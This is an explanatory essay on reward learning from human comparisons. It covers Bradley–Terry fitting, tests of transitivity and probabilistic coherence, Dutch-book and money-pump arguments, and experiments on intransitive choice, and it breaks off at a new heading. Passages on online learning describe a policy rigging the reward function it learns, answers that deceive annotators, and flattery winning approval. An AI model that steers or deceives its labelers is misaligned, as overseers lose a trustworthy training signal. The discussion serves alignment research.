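# Incoherent preferences in reward learning and how an optimizer could exploit them

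## How a system learns preferences from comparisons

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns its goal from human judgments or behaviour instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and developers have since used some version of it to train many leading language models.

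Learning from comparisons is appealing because people can recognise many things they cannot specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. They used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, collected in under an hour. In language models, RLHF is now one of several training stages, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers increasingly train directly on automated checks where these are possible, as with answers to mathematics problems, and use RLHF for the rest, above all style and the subtler things people want from an answer.

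### One comparison, followed through

Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better, a question with no single correct answer. Suppose a paid labeler picks the first, poem A, over the second, poem B. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected one. It doesn't include the labeler's reasons or show whether the same person would make the same choice tomorrow. Some interfaces let labelers rate how strong their preference is, but training usually uses only which poem they chose. The record also shows only that the labeler preferred one poem to the other, and both may be bad.

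*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking takes less work than comparing each pair separately, but it forces each labeler's choices into a single order. A labeler who would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when shown one pair at a time cannot report those preferences in a ranking.

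The next step is to fit a reward model to the records. OpenAI took a language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number for any prompt and answer. After training, the model should give poem A a higher number than poem B, and it should also give sensible numbers to poems that no labeler saw.

The next stage trains the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy receives a new prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage, so the labeler's verdict on the goldfish reaches the policy only through the reward model. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to raise the score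 tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### From scores to probabilities

A score of 3 means nothing until some rule connects it to what people choose. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

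$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score gap. If poem A scores 3 and poem B scores 2, the gap is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

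Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from the labelers' picks. For each record, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the labeler's pick, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picks A and 1.31 when the labeler picks B. The procedure then adjusts the scores to lower the total loss. If 73 of 100 labelers chose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is the logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1.

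That gap of 1 could mean that 73 of 100 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 are unsure and each would choose A about three times in four. The formula gives A the same modest advantage in both cases. Such cases are not rare, since the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

A second consequence is that score gaps add up. If A outscores B by 1 and B outscores C by 1, then A outscores C by 2, and the model must put the probability of preferring A to C at about 0.88, whatever people say when they compare A and C directly. No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model has this restriction because it gives each answer a single score and derives every comparison from those scores. A preference model, meaning any learned function that gives the probability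 that people prefer one option to another, may instead take both answers as input together, in which case the restriction need not apply.

Engineers sometimes adjust the formula because they know it is an approximation. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one option is far better. This adjustment accounts for random mistakes but not for errors that consistently lean one way.

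### Value learning more widely

RLHF is one case of value learning, a name for any design in which an agent infers what to pursue from human behaviour or feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older case that needs no comparisons. An algorithm observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns numbers to actions and outcomes) that the observed behaviour would maximise. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning can infer that the person ranks coffee highly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cautions that the robot's objective should be to maximise the person's reward, not to get coffee for itself. The robot gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

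The early algorithms assumed that people act optimally. Later ones relax this to "noisily rational" choice, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. Here $U$ is the option's expected value to the person, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Choice is random at $\beta = 0$ and approaches optimal as $\beta$ grows. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, so both methods assume that people have stable values and choose noisily based on them.

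Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that picture in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Psychologists have found that people respond to the framing of a question, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. These departures from optimal choice are systematic, so they do not average out over enough data as noise does. One could try to learn people's biases along with their values, but a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. The same actions fit a person who pursues some goal competently and a person who holds the opposite goal and is reliably wrong about how to reach it. A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second reading, so the system also needs some assumption about how people err that does not come from the data.

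In an assistance game, a person and a machine both act to maximise a reward function that only the person knows, so the machine must infer it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in a Minecraft-like world with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The machine watches a player start a house and helps to finish it without seeing the plan.

### Fixed labels and online learning

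Every step of the RLHF pipeline would work with a fixed set of labels collected a year earlier. The developer fits the reward model to those labels, freezes the model and trains the policy against it.

Christiano and colleagues instead ran three processes at the same time: the policy acted in its environment, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model updated on their answers while the policy trained against the latest version of that model. In this kind of online learning, the policy's behaviour helps determine which labels the reward model receives next.

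Practice with language models falls between the two. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle of labelling and training indefinitely, each time collecting comparisons from the newest policy, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Developers have since come to repeat the cycle more. According to Lambert, preference data works best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one, and the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds. Some companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users inside their products. A dataset that is fixed during one training run may therefore be part of a slower cycle, in which people judge an earlier model's answers to train a later model.

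A policy can affect the labels in several ways. Most obviously, it writes the candidate answers, and people can only judge what they see. The learner may also choose which answers people compare. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) pair the answer that currently looks best with either another strong candidate or the one whose comparison with it is most uncertain. The method is designed to save labelling effort, not to bias the outcome, but the choice of questions does depend on the model's current estimates. Finally, the policy may change the people who judge the answers. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that answers can fool annotators into approving of something unhelpful, which rewards deception. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences,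 so a high approval rate cannot by itself distinguish a system that serves what people want from one that has shaped what they want.

A policy can steer what the reward model learns only if learning happens online. With a fixed set of labels, the reward model depends only on data that existed before the policy produced anything, so the policy can score well or badly on it but cannot change it. Online, the labels depend on the policy and the reward model depends on the labels, so different behaviour now can lead to a different reward function later. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how human feedback becomes a target for optimisation once an agent maximises its reward function while still learning it.

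An open loop of this kind is necessary for steering but does not guarantee it. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after a single answer, which the current reward model scored. An answer therefore earned no extra reward for making a later reward model give higher scores. Steering would be rewarded only if something in the system gave weight to that later effect, such as a policy that plans over a long horizon and can predict how its feedback turns into reward. Labels can still drift without such planning. If labelers are swayed by a certain kind of flattering answer, the next reward model will rate flattery higher, and the next policy will produce more of it.

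### Exploiting a reward model and steering one

"Gaming the reward" can describe two different failures, and the difference matters for anyone trying to prevent them.

The first is scoring well on a fixed, faulty reward model. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Early play had covered only some of the situations that the trained agent would later reach, so the reward model had captured only part of the game. Human confusion did not cause the failure, because the labels came from a program that consistently compared true game scores.

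In the second failure, the system influences which reward function it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is the easier goal. A child who adopts it gets 10 units of reward, while one who adopts medicine gets 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. None of the scores is faulty, and the child does very well by the goal it learned, but it determined that goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's choices can shift the reward function it expects to learn.

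Fresh labels would have exposed the Pong agent's endless volleys, which is why Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback should continue throughout training. But continued feedback also gives a system the chance to influence the labels it learns from.

The child's trick also depends on the parents' disagreement. If both were certain to give the same answer, it would not matter which one the child asked. Real feedback offers many more opportunities like this, because people disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently when a question is reworded or asked on another day. The model fitted to their answers can also be inconsistent, as can the learner's beliefs about what people value, and these kinds of inconsistency may have different consequences. The question is whether a system that learns what people want while acting on it could exploit such contradictions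 to end up with a goal that is easier to satisfy than the one people would have wanted it to learn.

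## What it means for preferences and probabilities to be coherent

Feedback can be contradictory in several ways, each with its own exact test. The same data can pass one test and fail another, so the choice of test can determine whether labelers seem confused or merely seem to disagree with each other.

### Choices between pairs

Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that someone picks A over B when they must pick one, so $P_{BA} = 1 - P_{AB}$. This probability can describe one person who answers the same question many times, or a population in which each person answers once.

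The mildest requirement is weak stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time:

$$P_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \Rightarrow \ P_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that A is chosen over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least 0.5, then $P_{AC}$ is too. As Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), this holds exactly when each option can be given a number such that the option with the higher number always wins the majority. Only majorities count, so the test treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Strong stochastic transitivity also takes the size of the majorities into account. Under the same conditions, it requires $P_{AC}$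 to be at least as large as the larger of $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

Another approach supposes that every choice comes from a complete and consistent ranking, but that the ranking varies from person to person, or from moment to moment in one person. $P_{AB}$ is then the share of rankings that put A above B. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend this mixture model as the proper test of whether individuals are transitive. It limits the numbers because any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. If 90% of rankings have A above B and 90% have B above C, at least 80% must have both, so at least 80% must have A above C. In general,

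$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

With up to five options, the probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when this inequality holds for every three options taken in every order. With more than five, the inequality is still necessary but no longer sufficient. A full list of conditions has 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven. However, a computer can check a particular set of probabilities without writing out the list.

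The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still. Because score gaps add, odds multiply. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, A must beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94. A figure of 0.80 would break the rule, and so would 0.99. Probabilities that obey the Bradley–Terry rule pass all the other tests, but the reverse is not true:

| $P_{AB}$ | $P_{BC}$ | $P_{AC}$ | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}$ | Mixture of rankings | Bradley–Terry |
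|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | passes | passes | 0.66 | passes | passes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | passes | passes | 0.80 | passes | fails |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | passes | fails | 0.95 | passes | fails |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | passes | fails | 1.20 | fails | fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | 1.00 | passes | fails |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | fails | fails | 1.10 | fails | fails |

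The row of thirds is the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. A group of labelers split this way would produce cyclic data, which is why Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that a failure of weak stochastic transitivity is not evidence that any individual has intransitive preferences.

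If each option in a cycle beats the next with the same probability, a mixture of consistent rankings can produce the cycle only when that probability is at most two-thirds. At 0.7, the sum is 1.1, which no such mixture can produce. The row with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is worse by this measure, at 1.2, although it contains no cycle. A usually beats B, B usually beats C and A usually beats C, as in a consistent ranking, but 0.6 is far too low for A over C, and a check for cycles alone would miss this.

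A reward model can represent only the first row. The best fit to an even cycle gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. The fitted model then looks just like one trained on people who had no preference between the options, even if 70% of the choices went the same way round the cycle.

### Wording and order

Unlike transitivity, which relates answers to different questions, invariance to wording relates answers to the same question asked in different words. If the content is the same, $P_{AB}$ should be the same. The philosopher Frank Ramsey treated this as basic in the 1926 essay that founded much of the subject. He thought it would be absurd for someone's choice to "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered" (quoted by Vineberg in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). The matching rule for beliefs, extensionality, requires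 two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability.

The hard part is deciding when two wordings have the same content. "Ninety of 100 patients survive" and "ten of 100 patients die" describe the same outcome, but asking which answer is more helpful and asking which is more honest are different questions. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. Without a rule like this, a person could explain away any inconsistency by drawing finer distinctions between the options. A test for framing effects that uses the rule therefore depends on a judgment about which differences should matter.

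Invariance to order requires that a person choose A over B equally often whether A comes first or second. Suppose a labeler picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the two orders are equally common, A wins 60% of the time overall, and this average hides the effect of position. Similarly, a judge who always picks whichever answer comes first picks each answer in a pair 50% of the time, and so passes every test in the table. Low rates of cycling therefore don't rule out order effects, which require a separate test that swaps the options.

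Someone who updates by Bayes' rule ends with the same probabilities after hearing two facts in either order. A learner whose final probabilities depend on the order has treated the order itself as evidence. The order sometimes is evidence, as when a first question teaches the listener something about the second, because the two sequences then have different content.

### Probabilities at one time

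A learner also assigns probabilities, for instance to guesses about what a person wants. The axioms of probability require that no probability be negative, that a certain event have probability 1, and that, when two events cannot both happen, the probability of either happening be the sum of their probabilities.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that turns a violation of these axioms into a guaranteed loss. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If it considers these probabilities fair prices, it will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the first outcome happens and 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the second does. It has then paid 1.1 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. Filbry and colleagues use such bets to check language models' forecasts. One of their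 checks is that a narrower event must not be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so a film cannot be likelier to score 95% or higher with critics than to score 90% or higher.

The mixture test for preferences is a Dutch-book test. Suppose a learner believes that a user has one fixed ranking of A, B and C, and gives probability 0.7 to each of the statements "the user ranks A above B", "the user ranks B above C" and "the user ranks C above A". At those probabilities, it would pay 2.1 for three tickets that each pay 1 if the corresponding statement is true. No ranking makes more than two of the statements true, so the learner would lose at least 0.1.

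The same three numbers are harmless if they are forecasts of three separate choices, because a person can choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. A learner can therefore have coherent beliefs about an inconsistent person, so evidence that people's choices form cycles does not by itself show that a system that learns from them has contradictory beliefs. A learner can also have incoherent beliefs about someone whose choices are consistent.

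### Probabilities across time

Coherence also limits how a learner may expect its probabilities to change. Conservation of expected evidence is the requirement that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities that the learner expects to hold after its next observation:

$$P(H) = \sum_z P(z)\,P_z(H).$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis, $z$ is a possible observation, and $P_z(H)$ is the probability the learner will give $H$ after seeing $z$. Suppose a learner gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that a user wants short answers, and is about to ask the user. If "yes" would raise this probability to 0.9 and "no" would lower it to 0.4, the learner must give "yes" a probability of 0.2, because $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The learner may be sure that the answer will change its probability for the hypothesis, but the expected change must be zero. Theorems about whether an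 agent can steer the reward function it learns use this property.

Updating by Bayes' rule guarantees conservation. Most machine-learning models do not update exactly this way, so they lack this guarantee, as Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues point out in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026). The paper defines the requirement for a particular question, model state and set of future data, so a model can satisfy it for one question and violate it for another.

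A learner is open to a Dutch book across time if its current probability is not a weighted average of the probabilities it may move to. Suppose it gives a hypothesis probability 0.5 now but will move to 0.8 if the user says yes and to 0.6 if the user says no. A trader who knows this pays the learner 0.5 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the hypothesis is true. After the user answers, the trader sells the ticket back at the learner's new price. The learner loses 0.3 after a yes and 0.1 after a no, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

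That trade works because both future prices are higher than the present one. It fails against a learner that assigns the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and expects to move to 0.9 or 0.4 with equal chance, since the trader might have to sell the ticket back at 0.4. But the average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65, so this learner also breaks the rule, and the trader can exploit it by adding one more contract. At the start, the trader buys the ticket for 0.5 and sells the learner a contract that will pay whatever probability the learner gives the hypothesis after the answer. The learner pays 0.65 for the contract, which is what it expects the contract to pay on average. When the answer comes, the learner collects 0.9 or 0.4 on the contract and spends the same amount buying back the ticket. It is left with a loss of 0.15 in either case, the difference between the 0.65 it paid and the 0.5 it received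 at the start.

Building on an argument by the philosopher David Lewis, Reason and colleagues calculate how much a trader can extract if the learner must always be able to cover its bets. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, let $D$ be the gap between the present probability and the average expected one. The largest sure loss is a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of the learner's wealth, or about 13% when $D$ is 0.15. A small incoherence therefore allows only a small sure loss in any one such round. The loss does not measure accuracy, and an incoherent learner may well be closer to the truth than a coherent one that started with bad information.

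### Things that look like incoherence

Random error is the most common source of apparent contradiction. Someone who compares three options in pairs and flips a coin for each comparison can produce eight patterns of answers. Two of these are cycles, so they will produce a cycle one time in four. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are free of cycles, so they will produce a cycle nearly nine times in ten. Yet their underlying probabilities are all 0.5 and pass every test. Applying the tests properly requires enough repeated choices to estimate the probabilities.

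However, assuming enough error can explain almost any pattern of choices. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, one reanalysis found that apparently intransitive choices between gambles were consistent with transitive preferences plus noise, but only if people made errors more than a quarter of the time on some choices.

Noise can also produce lopsided choice patterns from stable preferences. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) models a person who recalls impressions of what the options are worth until confident enough to choose. Confidence depends on both the average of these impressions and how much they vary. The person can therefore choose less consistently between two options when the gap in their worth is wide but variable than when it is narrow but steady. The modelled person always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but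 can violate the strong version, so a violation of strong stochastic transitivity is only weak evidence of contradictory values.

Disagreement between people can produce a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox, but it cannot make the results fail the mixture test as long as the same population judges every pair. Labelling projects often don't meet that condition. If one group of contractors compares A with B and another compares B with C, the combined results may fail the test even though every contractor has a consistent ranking.

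Some preferences are missing. A person may be unable to say whether they would rather have an apple or an orange, which is different from finding the two equally good. Gustafsson separates the cases by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between the fruits will take the apple if it comes with ten cents, but someone who cannot compare them will often still be unable to choose. Forcing a choice hides this difference. Suppose a person who cannot compare the fruits picks the orange half the time, with or without the ten cents, but nearly always prefers the apple with ten cents to the apple alone. The orange then ties with both versions of the apple even though one version clearly beats the other, so the person's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity without the person having contradicted themselves.

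People also change their minds for good reasons. A labeler who preferred A to B and B to C in March, and C to A in June, may have learned something about A in between. An analyst who pools the March and June labels will find a cycle that the labeler never held at any one time. Similarly, someone who raises their probability for a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 after hearing a good argument has not been incoherent, provided they did not already expect to reach 0.9 whatever they heard.

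### The money-pump argument

Cycles and violations of the axioms are easy to define, but showing that they are a defect takes a further argument. For cyclic preferences, the classic argument is the money pump. Suppose someone who has A prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader offers them C in exchange for A and a small fee, then B for C and another fee, then A for B and a third fee. The person accepts each offer and ends up with A again, having paid three fees.

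The argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least some small amount to get it. It also assumes that the person judges each offer by the options still open, whatever happened earlier. Finally, it assumes that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that a person's preferences are at fault if even one possible situation, however unlikely, would force them to do so.

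This pump fails if the person knows the whole series of offers and looks ahead. They can predict that after accepting B they would pay to get A back, and they prefer C to A minus the fee, so they stop at C. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe a pump that works on people who look ahead. In the version Gustafsson gives in his book, the trader first offers to let the person keep A for a small fee and end the matter there. If they refuse, they may swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, they may swap A for C. The person reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. They prefer A to B by more than the fee, so they pay, although they could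 have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The remaining option is to decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. Gustafsson sees a problem with each way this could work. If the person still prefers C when the last offer comes, refusing it goes against their own preference. If the decision changes the preference, the person escaped the pump only by giving up the cyclic preferences, which supports the argument. If the decision makes it impossible to accept, the person has used self-binding, which was not among the original options and which the trader could make expensive.

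These replies bear on whether cyclic preferences are rational. They do not show that an agent with such preferences would lose money, since a machine built to refuse all trades would lose none. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument does not aim to show that avoiding cycles is useful. The distinction matters for AI because people have used such arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have coherent preferences, as Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He objects that the conclusions are not theorems, since they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

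The weakest case is missing preferences. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple, but their preferences don't require either swap. They can protect themselves by refusing anything worse than what they have already turned down, and they never have to act against a preference to do so. With cyclic preferences, the same rule can require refusing an option they prefer to the one they have.

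### The Dutch-book argument and the option of declining

The Dutch-book argument for probabilities assumes that if someone believes a claim to degree $q$, then $q$ is a fair price for them to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. By the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose prices break the probability axioms can be offered a set of bets that are each fair at those prices but together guarantee a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss. The conclusion is that one ought to obey the axioms.

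This is weak as a warning about losses, as Vineberg says. An incoherent agent can decline to bet. It may never meet a bookmaker who exploits it, and one who took the opposite side of every bet would give the agent a guaranteed profit. The bets may also be fair individually but not together. A person who has four dollars and needs two for the bus home might risk two on either of two bets, but would be foolish to take both.

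One reply is that no one can avoid betting. *Dutch books and decision theory* treats every decision as a forced choice among wagers, since doing nothing also has uncertain results. This is true, but having to make some choice doesn't force anyone to accept the particular bets that make up a Dutch book.

Ramsey's idea supplies a better reply. On this reading, the agent's fault is that it values the same thing in two ways, and the bookmaker only dramatises this. The agent who gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 values a certain payment of 1 at 1.1 when it comes as two tickets. Refusing to buy the tickets prevents the loss but doesn't resolve the conflict between the two valuations. Vineberg accepts a limited version of this reply, in which incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates its options, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices. Incoherence need not be irrational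 overall, since someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may sensibly doubt it, although the probability axioms require certainty.

An ordinary preference model cannot decline to judge a pair unless an engineer adds that option. It returns a probability for every pair it receives, and training uses that number. This resembles the forced betting that philosophers use as a test case, in which an agent must post odds and accept any bets at those odds. Even then, an agent with incoherent odds is sure to lose only if someone is trying to profit and can find the right bets. Incoherence in a preference model therefore makes exploitation possible, but whether it does harm depends on what the rest of the system rewards.

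Arguments from Dutch books across time face further objections. The trader's scheme works only if the agent's way of updating is fixed and known in advance, so it counts against a plan to update badly but not against an unplanned change of mind. The argument also implies that some sensible people are irrational. Vineberg describes a person who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, she will put the probability at 0.1. A trader could profit from the gap between her present belief and the one she expects to hold, but she would be wrong to lower her confidence today. Similarly, a man who has just taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly should predict that belief without adopting it.

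A learner can be in the same position as the man who took the drug. Suppose it will treat every approving label as accurate evidence of what people value, and it can predict that flattery will win approval. Its estimate of how much people value flattery will then predictably rise. Raising the estimate now to restore coherence would be a mistake, because the error is in how the learner will update.

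## Intransitive choices in individuals and groups

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences between simple gambles form cycles. His participants saw two gambles at a time, from a set of five, and had to pick one. A wheel showed each gamble's chance of winning, and the gambles with better chances had smaller prizes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, repeated the experiment with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

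| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Tversky thought that some people compare gambles one feature at a time. From gamble a to gamble e, the chance of winning rises by 1/24 at each step and the prize shrinks. Such a person ignores a difference of 1/24 and takes the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the chances of winning a and e differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the person chooses e over a for its better odds, which completes a cycle.

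Eighteen people volunteered, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles in a screening task. Each made all 10 comparisons 20 times, with other choices mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they picked more than half the time, and concluded that individuals could be intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues found 110 studies after 1985 that cited the experiment as demonstrating that people violate transitivity or rational choice.

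In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a corrected test and found that only one of the violations of transitivity he had reported was statistically significant. The others could have arisen by chance, which easily produces cycles when someone is nearly indifferent between the options.

Regenwetter and colleagues add that the Condorcet paradox can arise within one person. They imagine a professor who teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, each in a different building, and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Her ranking of the places is consistent on any given day, but over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

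They therefore applied the mixture-of-rankings test, which lets a person's ranking change from one choice to the next. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies that no mixture of rankings would produce exactly, but only one participant's frequencies deviated by clearly more than chance would explain. If the ten people Tversky screened out would all have passed, there would be one failure among 18 people, about as many as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

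Their own experiment used 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, one had gambles that were all worth the same on average, and one used prizes such as movie rentals instead of money. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two failed the test, and both came from the same student. The test could detect violations, since it rejected the mixture 77% of the time in simulations with choice probabilities that no mixture could produce. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and describe a similar shift, with early replications supporting his findings and later research casting doubt on them.

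### Error rates and better evidence for individual cycles

The mixture test can also miss intransitive choices. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a person who answers the same three questions in 100 separate rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is cyclic, but the totals pass the test because they are almost identical to those of someone who switches between three consistent rankings (66% each for A over B, B over C and C over A).

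To address this, Birnbaum looks at the whole pattern of answers in each round and measures how often people err. If a person asked the same question twice in a round gives different answers, Birnbaum treats one of them as an error. With an error rate of $e$, the two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a 32% reversal rate implies a 20% error rate. An analyst who knows the error rate for each question can estimate how many cyclic patterns are accidents. Birnbaum also thinks the data contradict the mixture test's assumption that each choice is independent of the others. He nevertheless agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming".

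Butler and Pogrebna found stronger evidence in a 2018 experiment, in which 100 people compared the gambles in 11 sets of three, answering every question twice. In one set, gamble X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. Butler and Pogrebna expected people to choose the gamble more likely to pay the larger amount. That rule gives a cycle, since X beats Y and Y beats Z with probability 2/3 each, and Z beats X with probability 5/9.

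People did make cyclic choices, but mostly in the opposite direction to the predicted cycle. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reports that 26 of the 100 participants chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z on both occasions, while nobody gave the predicted cycle twice. After allowing for errors, he estimates that 51% of participants truly had this cyclic preference (confidence interval 40% to 62%). Two other sets gave convincing estimates of 34% and 38%, and the average across all 11 sets was 18%. Birnbaum thinks the pattern fits regret theories better, in which people choose partly to avoid missing out on a much larger prize.

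These cycles are probably real, although the 51% estimate is the least reliable of the three. Birnbaum's model assumes that true preferences stay the same across the two rounds. But participants had to rank the gambles in each set between rounds, and in the set with the highest estimate, the number giving this cycle then fell from 59 to 39. The model fitted the other two sets well. The drop may mean that asking for a ranking removes some cycles, though the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the ranking.

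Another reanalysis, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), also found apparent cycles in a minority of people. It used data from 30 people choosing between lotteries, 18 of whom the original researchers had classed as intransitive. Models that allow cycles best fit only seven people, transitive models best fit 14, and the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. All of these experiments used gambles with awkward trade-offs between risk and reward, and several were designed to provoke cycles. They show that a person can have cyclic preferences, but they don't measure how often this happens when people compare pairs of chatbot answers.

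### Cycles that no member of the group has

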